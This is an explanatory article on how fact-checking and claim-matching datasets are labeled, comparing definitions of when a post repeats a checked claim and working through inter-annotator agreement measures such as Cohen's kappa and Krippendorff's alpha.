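# Subjective Annotation in Misinformation Datasets and the Reliability of Fact-Checking Labels

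## How fact-checking datasets get their labels

Automated fact-checking is a field of computer science that develops software to help journalists find factual claims, recognise the ones that someone has already checked, and judge whether they are true. The software learns from datasets, which are collections of examples that each come with an answer, or label. Researchers hold back some of the examples to measure how well the software works. Nearly every label depends on somebody's judgement about a short and often ambiguous piece of text.

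A fact-check is an article that examines a public statement, sets out the evidence and gives a verdict such as "false" or "half true". PolitiFact concentrates on US politicians and Snopes on rumours and urban legends, while Full Fact works in Britain. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a university research centre, keeps a worldwide list of fact-checking organisations. Its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries at the start of June 2026.

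Many fact-checkers add a ClaimReview tag to their articles, a block of code that lets software such as search engines read the main facts of a fact-check without interpreting the prose. Its fields hold a summary of the claim, the name of whoever made it, the date, the verdict and the address of the article. Ryan (2024), in *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?*, gives an example from PolitiFact. The singer Taylor Swift wrote on Instagram in October 2018 that the politician Marsha Blackburn had voted against renewing the Violence Against Women Act. The tag contains that claim, Swift's name, the verdict "Mostly True" and a link to the Instagram post. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), a guest post about Full Fact's work with the tag, explains that the format treats a claim as a statement that can appear in several places, so the tag has room for more links. Fact-checkers often leave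 some fields empty. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, a guide for publishers, recommends summarizing the claim in fewer than 75 characters, so the wording may differ a good deal from that of any post.

Fact-checkers have tagged more than 250,000 articles this way, according to Poynter (2025), a US journalism institute. In 2025, Google stopped giving tagged articles a special display in its search results, but the format remains open for anyone to use.

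One fact-check can apply to many posts because claims are often repeated. In *Combating Repeated Lies*, Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024) examined 1,204 fact-checks of political statements by the Spanish organisation Newtral and found that 24.8% of the false statements recurred, on average four times each. The true percentage is probably higher, since Newtral does not log every repetition it notices. When politicians repeat a claim, they may change the number, add a qualification or include the claim in a longer list of accusations. Larraz and colleagues counted a statement as a repetition if it kept the same topic and meaning, even if the number changed.

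Claims also spread between platforms. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, started from 340 claims on the social network X that had received Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. They found 140 of these claims on Bluesky, a rival network, within about two weeks. They checked at most 40 candidate posts per claim, so they may have missed some repeats.

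### Four judgements

Suppose a post says that the drug ivermectin makes men sterile. Somebody first has to decide whether the post makes a factual claim or is a joke, an opinion or a question. If it makes a claim, the next decision is whether the claim deserves a fact-checker's time, which researchers call check-worthiness. The third step, claim matching, is deciding whether an existing fact-check already covers the claim. A fact-checker has to gather evidence and decide whether the claim is true only if no existing fact-check covers it.

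The order saves work because a successful match spares a fact-checker hours of research. It also means early decisions can limit later ones. Arora and colleagues dropped 11 claims from their dataset because annotators saw no factual content in them, so the final figures exclude all match labels for those claims.

Claim matching received little research attention until Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) defined it as a separate task in *That is a Known Lie*. Given a claim worth checking and a collection of already checked claims, a system must rank the checked claims that can help verify the new one, or part of it, above those that cannot, so two claims can match without meaning the same thing.

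Shaar and colleagues give examples from the 2016 US presidential debates in which a statement differs widely from the checked claim it is paired with. The statement "Hillary wants to give amnesty" is paired with a claim that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders". Amnesty for immigrants and open borders are different policies, but a fact-check of one may help with the other. A longer sentence accuses Donald Trump of having backed the intervention in Libya and of having done business with its ruler, Gadhafi. It is paired with two checked claims, one for each accusation. Shaar and colleagues also examined 100 pairs from PolitiFact and judged that simple comparison of the wording would not link 48 of them.

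The 2020 dataset was deliberately built without a formal definition of a good match, using links that fact-checkers had already made. This was practical because it avoided a new round of labelling, but it left the journalists' criterion for a match unstated. Later projects have defined a match in several competing ways.

### Where match labels come from

Links by professional fact-checkers remain a major source of labels. After a debate or a big speech, PolitiFact often publishes an overview that links individual statements to its earlier fact-checks. Shaar and colleagues collected these overviews for 78 events and obtained 768 pairs of statements and fact-checks. For a second dataset, they took tweets that Snopes had linked in its articles. They had to read the tweets and discard some, because a fact-check may link to a tweet that makes a different claim or none at all.

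Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. To build their dataset, MultiClaim, they followed the links to social media posts in ClaimReview tags and the links to fact-checks in the warnings that Facebook and Instagram place on disputed posts. The dataset contains 205,751 fact-checks, 28,092 posts and 31,305 pairs that connect them. Three of the researchers then reread 100 random pairs and found that the text of the post made the checked claim in 87. The other 13 pairs were also correct, but a reader needed the attached picture or video to see the match, so a system that receives only the text lacks the evidence for the label.

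Ordinary users supply a second kind of link when they reply to a post with a fact-check. *CrowdChecked* (Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues, 2022) shows a thread that opens with the claim about ivermectin and sterility, where a user further down links to a fact-check. The researchers pair that article with the opening post, since the replies in between are irrelevant to the article. They searched Twitter for replies and quote tweets that linked to Snopes and gathered 332,660 pairs, more than ten times as many as MultiClaim has.

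Most of these pairs are probably wrong. A user may be answering the opening post or the reply above, and often the article does not address anything in the thread. Three annotators checked a sample of pairs, sorted by the share of words that the post had in common with the article's headline and subheading. About 63% of all pairs fell in the group with the least overlap, and fewer than 6% of the sampled pairs in that group were correct. Where the overlap was at least 40%, the share of correct pairs was mostly above 90%. Hardalov and colleagues therefore used similarity scores to choose which pairs to keep, and ended up with training sets of between 3,500 and 49,000 pairs. This filter favours posts that resemble the fact-check and discards many of the paraphrases that make claim matching difficult.

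The remaining source of labels is annotators who judge pairs one by one. An annotator is anyone who assigns labels, whether a hired worker, a journalist or a member of the research team. In the study by Arora and colleagues, software picked out 22 to 40 Bluesky posts for each claim, and two of the researchers each judged all 11,900 pairs of claim and post.

Their procedure illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The annotation schema is the question annotators answer and the options they can choose from. Here, annotators decided whether the Community Note was "applicable" or "not applicable" to the Bluesky post. Guidelines are the written rules and examples for applying the schema. Under these guidelines, a note applied if it both addressed a factual claim, an implication or missing context in the post and would help keep a reasonable reader from being misled.

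Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same items independently give the same answer. The two annotators agreed on 92.8% of the pairs. Such a percentage can overstate reliability when most pairs plainly do not match, so researchers also report kappa, a score that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The annotators resolved their 855 disagreements together, and when one exposed a gap in the rules, they refined the rules and reviewed earlier examples. The result is the gold label, which the dataset treats as correct but which is not guaranteed to be true. Arora and colleagues accept that reasonable annotators may differ on what counts as a match.

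The annotators found 916 applicable pairs, one for every 13 they read. Collecting links that fact-checkers or users have already left takes far less work, which is much of the reason the largest datasets depend on them.

### From a pair to a test score

Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, a public competition in claim matching built on MultiClaim, print a pair from their data. Stripped of dates, identification numbers and the German original, it comes down to this:

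| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Post | Mocks people who believe in elections, and says that an "occupier statute" would lapse if turnout fell below 50% |
| Checked claim | "Germany is an occupied country." |
| Match label | Match |

The post assumes, without stating it, that Germany is an occupied country, and comments on turnout. A fact-checker decided that the checked claim covered the post, and many readers would agree. Someone who looked only at what the post explicitly asserts might say the fact-check concerns a different claim. The dataset row has no field for recording that doubt.

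In training, the software receives many such rows and adjusts itself until it scores matching pairs higher than other combinations. Usually nobody has judged whether those other combinations match. Shaar and colleagues trained one of their systems on 614 statements from debates and speeches, each paired with all 16,636 checked claims from PolitiFact. They counted 614 of the roughly ten million combinations as matches and the rest as non-matches, though nobody had read them all. Hardalov and colleagues also had only matching pairs to train on, so their method contrasts each post with the articles paired with other posts in the same batch.

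For testing, researchers use posts that the system has not seen. In the competition that Peng and colleagues ran, each system returned ten checked claims for every post. Their measure, success@10, is the proportion of posts for which at least one of the ten is a recorded match:

success@10 = (test posts with a recorded match among the ten results) ÷ (all test posts)

If the German post were in the test set, a system would succeed if "Germany is an occupied country" appeared anywhere in its ten results. It would fail if it instead returned a fact-check about election turnout that no one had linked to the post, even if a journalist might find that fact-check useful.

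### When a match is wrong

A system that matches notes to posts too loosely attaches corrections to posts that did not make the claim. Arora and colleagues ran their own system on two days of Bluesky posts and had two annotators judge a sample of 186 matches in English. After discussion, the annotators accepted 135. The other 51, more than a quarter, would have put a note under a post it did not fit. In one anonymised example of such an error, a post says only that "that guy" is sorry because he got caught. The candidate note is about a celebrity's apology, and the language model deciding the match treated "that guy" as the celebrity. Errors like this publicly correct people for something they never said, which Arora and colleagues count among the harms of reusing notes.

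Even the figure of 135 depends on how the annotators resolved their disagreements. Before their discussion, both had accepted 117 of the matches, and at least one had accepted 165. The same output would therefore have been rated 63% correct if a match needed both votes and 89% correct if it needed only one.

A system that matches claims too cautiously misses repeated falsehoods. The version that Arora and colleagues chose, partly because it seldom attached a note wrongly, missed 271 of the 906 Bluesky posts to which the annotators had found that a note applied. Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* explains that the organisation compares newspaper sentences and other material with its own fact-checks, and can ask for a correction when a journalist or politician repeats a claim it has already checked. If the software does not recognise the repetition, Full Fact may never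 ask for the correction, and its staff may spend hours checking the claim again.

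## What it means for a post to repeat a checked claim

Whether a match is correct depends on how a project defines a match, and definitions differ. Full Fact has the strictest definition, under which two claims match if they "have the same truth conditions", meaning that no possible situation would make one true and the other false. A verdict on either claim therefore applies to the other.

Two sentences can be close in meaning without making the same claim. Full Fact gives the example of two reports that a politician said inflation had fallen to 2%, one naming Boris Johnson and the other Emmanuel Macron. Although only the name differs, one report could be true and the other false. Claims in different languages can match even if they share no words.

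Few real repetitions are this exact. A politician who changes a number changes the claim's truth conditions, though Larraz and colleagues counted such statements as repeats. Full Fact therefore accepts truth conditions that are approximately equal and, for some tasks, a match in only one direction. If inflation is exactly 2.9%, it is also about 3%, so an article confirming the first claim also confirms the second. But an article refuting the first doesn't settle the second, because inflation might be 3.1%. The date of a claim also matters. When Full Fact wrote in 2021, the claim that UK inflation was 2.5% had been true in only five months of the previous ten years, so a fact-check from one month may not apply to the same sentence in the next.

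### Four working definitions

Projects that label posts usually count a post as matching a checked claim if the existing fact-check would also address the post. In *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021) worked with messages from WhatsApp groups and from tiplines, which are phone numbers to which people forward suspicious messages. They counted two messages as a match if they contained "claims that can be served with one fact-check". They note that such messages do not always have the same meaning.

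Their annotators instead rated how similar the claims in two messages were, because not all of them were fact-checkers and asking them to imagine a hypothetical fact-check had proved unhelpful. They chose between "Very Similar", "Somewhat Similar", "Somewhat Dissimilar" and "Very Dissimilar", with a further option for messages that contained no claim or were in the wrong language. Under the guidelines, which tied the scale to the definition, one fact-check could serve a "Very Similar" pair completely and a "Somewhat Similar" pair in part.

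Two warnings that barbers spread the coronavirus by using the same cloth on several customers were labeled "Very Similar", although their wording differed throughout. A message about soldiers coming to Mumbai for a curfew of one to two weeks was labeled only "Somewhat Similar" to one announcing a ten-day military lockdown of Mumbai and Pune. Two almost identically worded warnings about fake pictures, one of the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi and the other of the cricketer Virat Kohli, were labeled "Very Dissimilar".

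Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) also group claims that the same fact-check can resolve, but use a yes-or-no label. They found that language models could handle the task by treating it as a related one, such as recognising paraphrases. This suggests that claims the same fact-check can resolve often mean the same thing, though not always.

Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, matched checked medical claims to whole news articles and blogs. Their annotators first decided whether the claim was there at all:

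- "Present" meant that some sentence or paragraph "literally or semantically contains the claim".
- "Suggestive" meant that the article related to the claim but no particular passage contained it. The guidelines give the example of an article that tells anecdotes about flu vaccines, and so suggests that they are useless or harmful, without ever saying so.
- "Not present" and "Can't tell" covered the rest.

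Annotators who chose "Present" or "Suggestive" then answered a separate question about the article's stance on the claim. The options were "Supporting", "Contradicting", "Neutral" and, again, "Can't tell". "Neutral" covered articles that took no side as well as those that gave arguments for both.

In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge 16,000 pairs of posts and checked claims from MultiClaim. A checked claim is relevant to a post only if the statements in the post imply it and it is "potentially useful for verifying the post's veracity". Annotators answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot tell". The team later reviewed every "Cannot tell" and changed it to "Yes" or "No", so users of the dataset cannot see which pairs the annotators could not decide on.

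Arora and colleagues define a Community Note as matching a post if it "would help prevent a reasonable reader from being misled" by what the post claims, implies or leaves out. When they later had a language model apply the same definition, they specified that a note does not apply if it merely concerns the same topic or people, adds background that would hardly change how anyone understands the post, or gives a correction the post already contains. But a note can apply to a post that is entirely true if the post is misleading without it.

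The wording can shift even within a paper. Arora and colleagues write in describing their annotation screen that annotators picked posts "expressing the same underlying claim", which is narrower than the definition above. Pikuliak and colleagues checked their fact-checkers' links by asking whether the post made the checked claim, but they judged their search software's results by asking whether the fact-check was "valid and useful for the post".

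### Implied claims

Judged strictly by truth conditions, a post that only implies a checked claim does not match it, because the post usually says something else as well. The four working definitions are less strict, to varying degrees.

Vykopal and colleagues require a fairly strong implication between the post and the claim. One post in their data reports that 75 residents of a retirement home in Graz received the vaccine and only nine are still alive. The candidate claim was that 70% of people in hospital with Covid-19 are fully vaccinated, which supposedly proves that the vaccine does not work. Both statements attack the vaccine, but neither follows from the other, and the recorded answer is "No".

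Srba and colleagues count a claim as present even when a post only hints at it. Anecdotes about flu vaccines, for example, do not logically imply that the vaccines are useless, so an annotator strictly following Vykopal and colleagues might reject the pair. An annotator using the medical schema would label it "Suggestive". That schema separates stated claims ("Present") from hinted ones ("Suggestive"), but Srba and colleagues combine the two in their published totals, where 323 of 573 pairs count as present. The totals therefore do not show how many of the 323 depend on a hint.

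The similarity scale has no separate option for implied claims. An annotator who treats an implication as part of the message will rate the pair higher than one who compares only what the messages state. Arora and colleagues use the broadest criterion, under which a note can match a post because of what the post omits. A true statement that misleads by omission does not necessarily imply the false claim that the note was written to correct.

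### Partial overlap

Many posts make several claims, of which a fact-check covers only one. The "Somewhat Similar" rating is meant for these cases, and researchers who convert the four-point scale to a yes-or-no label must decide whether it counts as a match. In the data of Kazemi and colleagues, most annotators chose "Very Similar" for 261 of 2,343 pairs and "Somewhat Similar" for another 121. The main analysis counts only the 261 as matches. An appendix also counts the other 121, which gives 46% more matches from the same annotations.

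The cutoff also determines which of the software's matches count as errors. Kazemi and colleagues examined 24 pairs that their software had matched wrongly under the stricter cutoff. Annotators had rated 16 of them "Somewhat Similar", and in all 16 the messages shared some claims but not others. A fact-checker who wanted to see every article that might help would have found most of those results useful.

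An article contains a claim if one of its passages does, even if the rest of the article is about something else. But that passage has to make the whole claim. For example, Srba and colleagues counted it as an error when software paired the claim that omega-3 fatty acids lower triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, with articles about other effects of omega-3.

Vykopal and colleagues likewise let one post match several checked claims. Their opening example is a Facebook post with four candidate claims, two of which are relevant. The phrase "potentially useful" can also cover a fact-check that would settle only part of the post.

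A public note is harder to divide, because readers see all of it. Arora and colleagues suggest that future systems could extract the one relevant sentence when a note applies only in part. They also describe a note correcting a post that says temperatures in a country are reaching 55°C today, when measurements are closer to 47°C. A new post says that 55°C is forecast for tomorrow. The note's measurements do not correct that forecast, even though both posts give the same place and temperature.

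### Posts that deny or mock the claim

Suppose somebody writes that only a fool would believe that ivermectin makes men sterile. A fact-check of the sterility claim concerns this post, but the post does not spread the claim. The post matches the checked claim if a match means "about the same claim", but not if it means "making the same claim".

Only Srba and colleagues record whether an article supports the checked claim it contains. Among the 309 pairs with a stance label, the article supported the claim in 203, contradicted it in 86 and was neutral in 20. The article therefore did not endorse the claim in about a third of the pairs, but a dataset that recorded only the claim's presence would treat all 309 alike. The proportion may well be different in social media posts, since this collection includes reputable health sites, which often write about false claims to correct them.

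Srba and colleagues also use stance to apply the fact-checker's verdict to the article. If the article supports the claim, the pair gets the claim's verdict. If the article contradicts the claim, the pair gets the opposite verdict, and if it is neutral, the verdict is "unknown". Reversing the verdict is too simple in some cases, because an article can contradict one false claim with another. For example, if an article rejected a false report that a vaccine killed a hundred people and falsely said it killed a thousand, the rule would label the pair true.

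The other three schemas have no stance question, and their definitions differ on whether a post that denies a claim counts. A denial fits the definition of Kazemi and colleagues, because one fact-check can serve both a person who repeats a claim and a person who disputes it. A denial does not fit the definition of Vykopal and colleagues if annotators take it literally, because a post that denies a claim does not imply it, even if the fact-check would be useful. Arora and colleagues exclude posts that already contain the relevant disagreement, because readers of those posts do not need the note.

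Mockery is hard to label even when annotators are asked about a post's stance, because someone who repeats a claim ironically uses the same words as someone who believes it. The annotator has to recognise the joke before choosing an answer.

### A German post under all four definitions

The German post in Peng and colleagues' paper, introduced in the previous section, combines implication, partial overlap and mockery. It opens with a joke that anyone who believes in elections must also believe that the Ordnungsamt cleans the kitchen. The Ordnungsamt is the municipal office that enforces local rules, and its name contains the German word for order or tidiness. In the post, the rule about turnout comes from a "Besatzerstatut", or occupier statute, under which a foreign administration supposedly governs only because people accept it by voting. Part of the text is the user's own, and the rest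 is transcribed from an attached picture.

The post matches the checked claim, "Germany is an occupied country", in Full Fact's one-directional sense. The post can be true only if Germany is occupied, so a fact-check showing that it is not occupied also refutes the post. The two do not have the same truth conditions, since Germany could be occupied without having any rule about turnout.

I assigned the labels in the following table by applying the four definitions; the research teams did not. In the last row, the fact-check takes the place of a Community Note.

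| Definition | Answer for the German post | Resulting match label |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | Somewhat Similar | No match, if only "Very Similar" counts |
| Srba and colleagues | Suggestive, then Supporting | Match |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Yes | Match |
| Arora and colleagues | Applicable | Match |

The first row is the hardest to classify. A fact-check on the occupation would deal with the whole post, because without an occupation there is no statute to lapse. By the definition alone, the pair could count as a match. But annotators rate how similar the claims are, which is a stricter test here, because a claim about turnout is not very similar to a claim about sovereignty.

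In the second row, an annotator could defend "Present" by pointing to the words about a foreign administration. "Suggestive" seems the better answer because no sentence states that Germany is occupied, but the choice makes no difference once the two answers are combined. The stance is "Supporting" because the post mocks people who vote and its author takes the occupation for granted.

For Vykopal and colleagues, the post implies the claim, and the fact-check would help verify the post. The note definition gives the same result because a reader who does not know the history might conclude that foreign powers still govern Germany.

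Suppose the post had instead mocked people who think Germany is occupied. One fact-check would still cover both statements, so the definition of Kazemi and colleagues would favour a match. The post would no longer imply the claim, so a literal reading of Vykopal and colleagues would give "No". The two datasets' labels would again differ, but the other way round.

### When both labels are right

Two datasets that define repetition differently can give the same pair opposite labels even if no annotator made a mistake. Using more annotators, or more careful ones, would not remove the conflict, because each group would still apply its own definition. Anyone who combines the datasets has to choose one definition and relabel the pairs that were labeled under another.

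Vykopal and colleagues mixed labels based on two definitions when they tested language models. In some tests, they first showed the models worked examples from the pairs that Pikuliak and colleagues had judged by whether the fact-check was "valid and useful for the post". They then scored the models against their own labels, which also require the post to imply the claim. The definitions are close, so the effect may be small. But if a fact-check is useful for a post that does not imply the checked claim, the pair could be a "Yes" in the examples and a "No" in the test, and a model that learned from the examples would be marked wrong.

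The definition also affects what a count of matches means. Arora and colleagues found 140 claims again on Bluesky, meaning that each claim's note applied to at least one post there. A post that repeats a claim to reject it does not count towards this total, but a true post that lacks context can. The total is therefore a better measure of how often notes could be reused than of how often people repeated claims.

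### Which definition suits which use

Fact-checkers group posts to see which unchecked claims are spreading most. This calls for a narrow definition of a match, because if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group. Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga (2025) built groups of checked claims this way in *MultiClaimNet*, and warn that a statement containing several claims can connect unrelated groups. The German post could connect claims about the occupation with claims about election turnout.

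Panchendrarajan and colleagues inspected every group of more than 20 claims in their two smaller collections and found no such mistakes. The risk is greater with long posts than with their material, since fact-checkers usually summarise a checked claim in a single sentence. For their largest collection, the researchers had language models compare the claims. Asking whether two claims were "the same" gave cleaner results than asking whether they were "similar".

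"Very Similar" is the best available answer to use for grouping posts, and pairs rated "Somewhat Similar" should stay apart. Kazemi and colleagues follow a comparable policy in the system they built for fact-checkers. It groups messages automatically only if their similarity score is above 0.95, and passes less similar candidates to a person to confirm or reject. Posts that deny the claim can stay in the group if the aim is to measure how much attention the claim receives, but must be removed to count how many people are spreading it.

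Alerts to fact-checkers can use a looser standard for a match, because an irrelevant article takes a journalist only a minute to read, far less than checking a claim a second time. The definition of Vykopal and colleagues suits this use well, as does the similarity scale if "Somewhat Similar" counts as a match. In the German pair, the stricter cutoff would have hidden a fact-check that refutes the entire post.

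A loose definition of a match can produce too many alerts when software monitors the news all day. Full Fact compares 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences a day, or as many as eight million pairs. If a loose definition let through one pair in 10,000, staff would have up to 800 alerts to read a day. Full Fact also needs to know whether a politician repeated the claim or disputed it before asking for a correction, and a definition based only on whether the fact-check is useful doesn't distinguish the two.

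Automatic replies on a tipline fall in between. Nobody checks the match before the reply goes out, so an error reaches the user. But the user asked for information, and the reply is private. A fact-check that covers only part of the message may still be welcome if the reply makes clear which part it covers.

A public correction needs the strictest test because it tells other readers that the post is misleading. Of the four definitions, only Arora and colleagues' was written for this purpose, and it rightly excludes posts that already contain the correction. "Present" together with "Supporting" would be a reasonable substitute, but "Suggestive" together with "Supporting" would be risky because the correction would then respond to something the post's author only hinted at and might deny having meant.

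A team that does not yet know how others will use its dataset does best to label whether a post contains the claim separately from whether the post supports it. Someone grouping posts can then use every pair in which the claim is present, while someone attaching corrections can use only the pairs in which the post supports it. If a single "Yes" covers both judgements, users cannot separate them afterwards. Arora and colleagues suggest a similar division for future systems, which would first check whether the post concerns the same people and event as the original claim, and then whether the note corrects what the post says. Separate labels require a second judgement on many pairs, which takes time and gives annotators one more thing to disagree about.

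## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It can be very high even for a label that annotators cannot apply consistently. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026), four annotators decided which disinformation narratives, if any, appeared in each of 958 social media claims about the climate. One narrative blames climate change on human influences other than greenhouse gases, such as aerosols and land use. Annotators chose it 12 times, but no two chose it for the same claim. Raw agreement on this label, averaged over all pairs of annotators, is still 99.4%, because they agreed that the narrative was absent from almost every claim.

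Annotators who ignored the text entirely would also agree fairly often. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two annotators who each use one label for 95% of items and another for 5%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90.5%, of the items. The various kappa scores all subtract this expected agreement in the same way:

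kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative score means less agreement than chance. The kappas differ in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance.

### Two annotators and 11,900 pairs

Arora and colleagues publish the full counts behind their match labels, so anyone can recalculate the scores. They began with 1,860 pairs from one week in May 2026, each made up of an X post and a Community Note that users had rated helpful. They could still retrieve the post for 1,551 pairs, of which 961 were in English. Software merged pairs that made the same claim, and a language model removed notes that depended on who had posted or on a particular picture or video. The annotators later dropped 13 more claims, including the 11 without factual content, which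 left 340.

The candidate posts came from 12.8 million Bluesky posts written over two weeks. For each claim, one search took the 20 posts whose wording overlapped most with the claim, and another took the 20 closest in meaning from the first search's top 1,000. The annotators therefore saw posts that resembled the claim, with a far higher share of matches than in a random sample. They saw the claim and its note beside the candidates and selected the posts to which the note applied. The data therefore don't distinguish posts that an annotator overlooked from posts that the annotator rejected.

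Before any discussion, their answers were as follows:

| | Annotator 2: match | Annotator 2: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: match | 674 | 258 | 932 |
| Annotator 1: no match | 597 | 10,371 | 10,968 |
| Total | 1,271 | 10,629 | 11,900 |

They agreed on 674 + 10,371 = 11,045 pairs, so raw agreement is 11,045 ÷ 11,900, or 92.8%.

Cohen's kappa, which applies when two annotators label the same items, estimates chance from how often each annotator used each label. Suppose both had handed out their labels at random but just as often as they really did. They would both have said "match" for about 932 × 1,271 ÷ 11,900 = 100 pairs, and both "no match" for about 10,968 × 10,629 ÷ 11,900 = 9,797. Before rounding, that makes 9,896 agreements, or 83.2% of all pairs. In counts, the formula becomes:

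Cohen's kappa = (11,045 − 9,896) ÷ (11,900 − 9,896) = 1,149 ÷ 2,004 = 0.573

Chance left room for 2,004 further agreements, and the annotators reached 57% of them.

### What the totals reveal

Annotator 2 said "match" 1,271 times, 36% more than Annotator 1, who said it 932 times. Annotator 2 alone saw a match in 597 pairs and Annotator 1 alone in 258, whereas random slips should split about evenly. Either Annotator 2 had a looser standard for a match or Annotator 1 overlooked more posts, but it is impossible to tell which from the counts.

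This difference limited how high Cohen's kappa could be. Even if Annotator 2 had accepted all of Annotator 1's matches, the two would still have disagreed on 339 pairs, and kappa would have been at most 0.83. Annotator 2 actually accepted 72% of Annotator 1's matches, and Annotator 1 accepted 53% of Annotator 2's.

The difference also affects the study's main finding. Annotator 1 found at least one matching Bluesky post for 127 of the 340 claims, and Annotator 2 for 145. The published share of recurring claims would have been 37% using only Annotator 1's labels and 43% using only Annotator 2's. After discussion, it was 41%.

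### Measures for other kinds of data

Fleiss' kappa allows for more than two annotators, provided every item receives the same number of labels. Agreement on one item is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer:

agreement on an item = sum over all answers of n × (n − 1) ÷ (c × (c − 1))

Here c is the number of annotators and n is the number who chose a given answer. If two of three annotators say "match" and the third says "no match", agreement is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (3 × 2), or one third. Observed agreement is the average over all items. To find expected agreement, Fleiss pools the labels of all annotators, squares each answer's share of the total and adds up the squares.

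Because of this pooling, Fleiss' kappa counts a difference in how often annotators say "match" as disagreement, whereas Cohen's kappa allows for some of that difference in the expected agreement. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling for the most common situation, in which several annotators label a small sample and one person labels everything else, because it matters then whether any other annotator would have produced the same labels. The choice seldom changes the score much. For the 11,900 pairs, the method used by Fleiss gives 0.572, compared with 0.573 for Cohen's.

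Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels and with answers that are closer together or further apart:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement, the average distance between two labels on the same item, with expected disagreement, the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool. For yes-or-no labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. On the four-point similarity scale that Kazemi and colleagues used, "Very Similar" could be treated as closer to "Somewhat Similar" than to "Very Dissimilar". Alpha would also have suited their Bengali data, because it can handle missing labels and one annotator finished only part of the work. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the distances, and different choices give different scores for the same labels.

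Alpha pools the annotators' labels, so it is closer to Fleiss' kappa than to Cohen's, as Artstein and Poesio show. In large samples, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are practically identical. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, instead equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two annotators give unordered labels and none are missing.

Randolph's free-marginal kappa ignores how often annotators used each label. It assumes that chance would spread the answers evenly, so with k possible answers the expected agreement is always 1 ÷ k:

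Randolph's kappa = (k × observed agreement − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

For the 11,900 pairs, Randolph's kappa is 2 × 0.928 − 1, or about 0.86. With two annotators, it is also called Bennett's S or PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). It suits cases where annotators have no reason to expect one answer more than another. Artstein and Poesio object that researchers can raise the score by adding answers that nobody uses. If Arora and colleagues had offered a "cannot tell" option that neither annotator chose, Randolph's kappa would have risen from 0.86 to 0.89.

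Positive agreement concerns a single label, usually the rare one that a project wants to find:

positive agreement = 2 × both said "match" ÷ (2 × both said "match" + all splits)

Positive agreement for the 11,900 pairs is 1,348 ÷ (1,348 + 855), or 0.61. The calculation leaves out the 10,371 pairs that both annotators rejected, so the measure is useful when a dataset contains many obvious non-matches. However, it does not correct for agreement by chance.

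### The pairs that the system selected

Arora and colleagues' second set of labels covers a random sample of 186 matches from their system's output, which they used to test its accuracy. Both annotators accepted 117 of these and both rejected 21. Annotator 1 alone accepted 27, and Annotator 2 alone accepted 21.

Raw agreement is 138 ÷ 186, or 74.2%. Annotator 1 accepted 144 pairs in all and Annotator 2 accepted 138, so chance alone would produce about 107 joint acceptances and 11 joint rejections. Together that is 63.3% of the pairs, which gives:

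Cohen's kappa = (0.742 − 0.633) ÷ (1 − 0.633) = 0.297

Arora and colleagues report raw agreement and Cohen's kappa for both sets. The other scores in this table follow from their counts.

| Measure | All 11,900 pairs | 186 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92.8% | 74.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.573 | 0.297 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.572 | 0.298 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.86 | 0.48 |
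| Positive agreement | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Positive agreement rises from 0.61 on the full set to 0.83 on the selected pairs, while every other score falls. It rises because most of the selected pairs do match, and two people who both say "match" three times out of four will often say it together by chance. Random labels at the annotators' own rates would give a positive agreement of 0.76 on the selected pairs but only 0.09 on the full set, so the annotators improve on chance much less on the selected pairs. Correcting positive agreement for chance with the kappa formula gives exactly Cohen's kappa in both cases.

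Among the selected pairs, the annotators had trouble agreeing on the rare label, "no match". The same formula applied to these rejections gives 42 ÷ (42 + 48), or 0.47. This disagreement matters because the sample was meant to count the system's errors, and each rejection is an error.

Arora and colleagues defend the low kappa on the grounds that close candidates are hard to judge and that careless reading caused many of the disagreements. The first point is fair, since the system had already removed the easy non-matches. Careless reading helps explain the score, but it doesn't make the original labels more reliable. The score is also imprecise because the sample is small, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.45. The real uncertainty is greater because half of the 48 disagreements involved only two notes.

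### Why scores from different datasets cannot be ranked

Imagine two annotators who each give the correct label 95% of the time, whether or not a pair matches, and who make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of pairs in any dataset. Cohen's kappa nevertheless depends heavily on how many of the pairs are true matches:

| True matches in the dataset | Cohen's kappa | "Match" labels that are correct |
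|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 8% | 0.56 | 62% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 16% |

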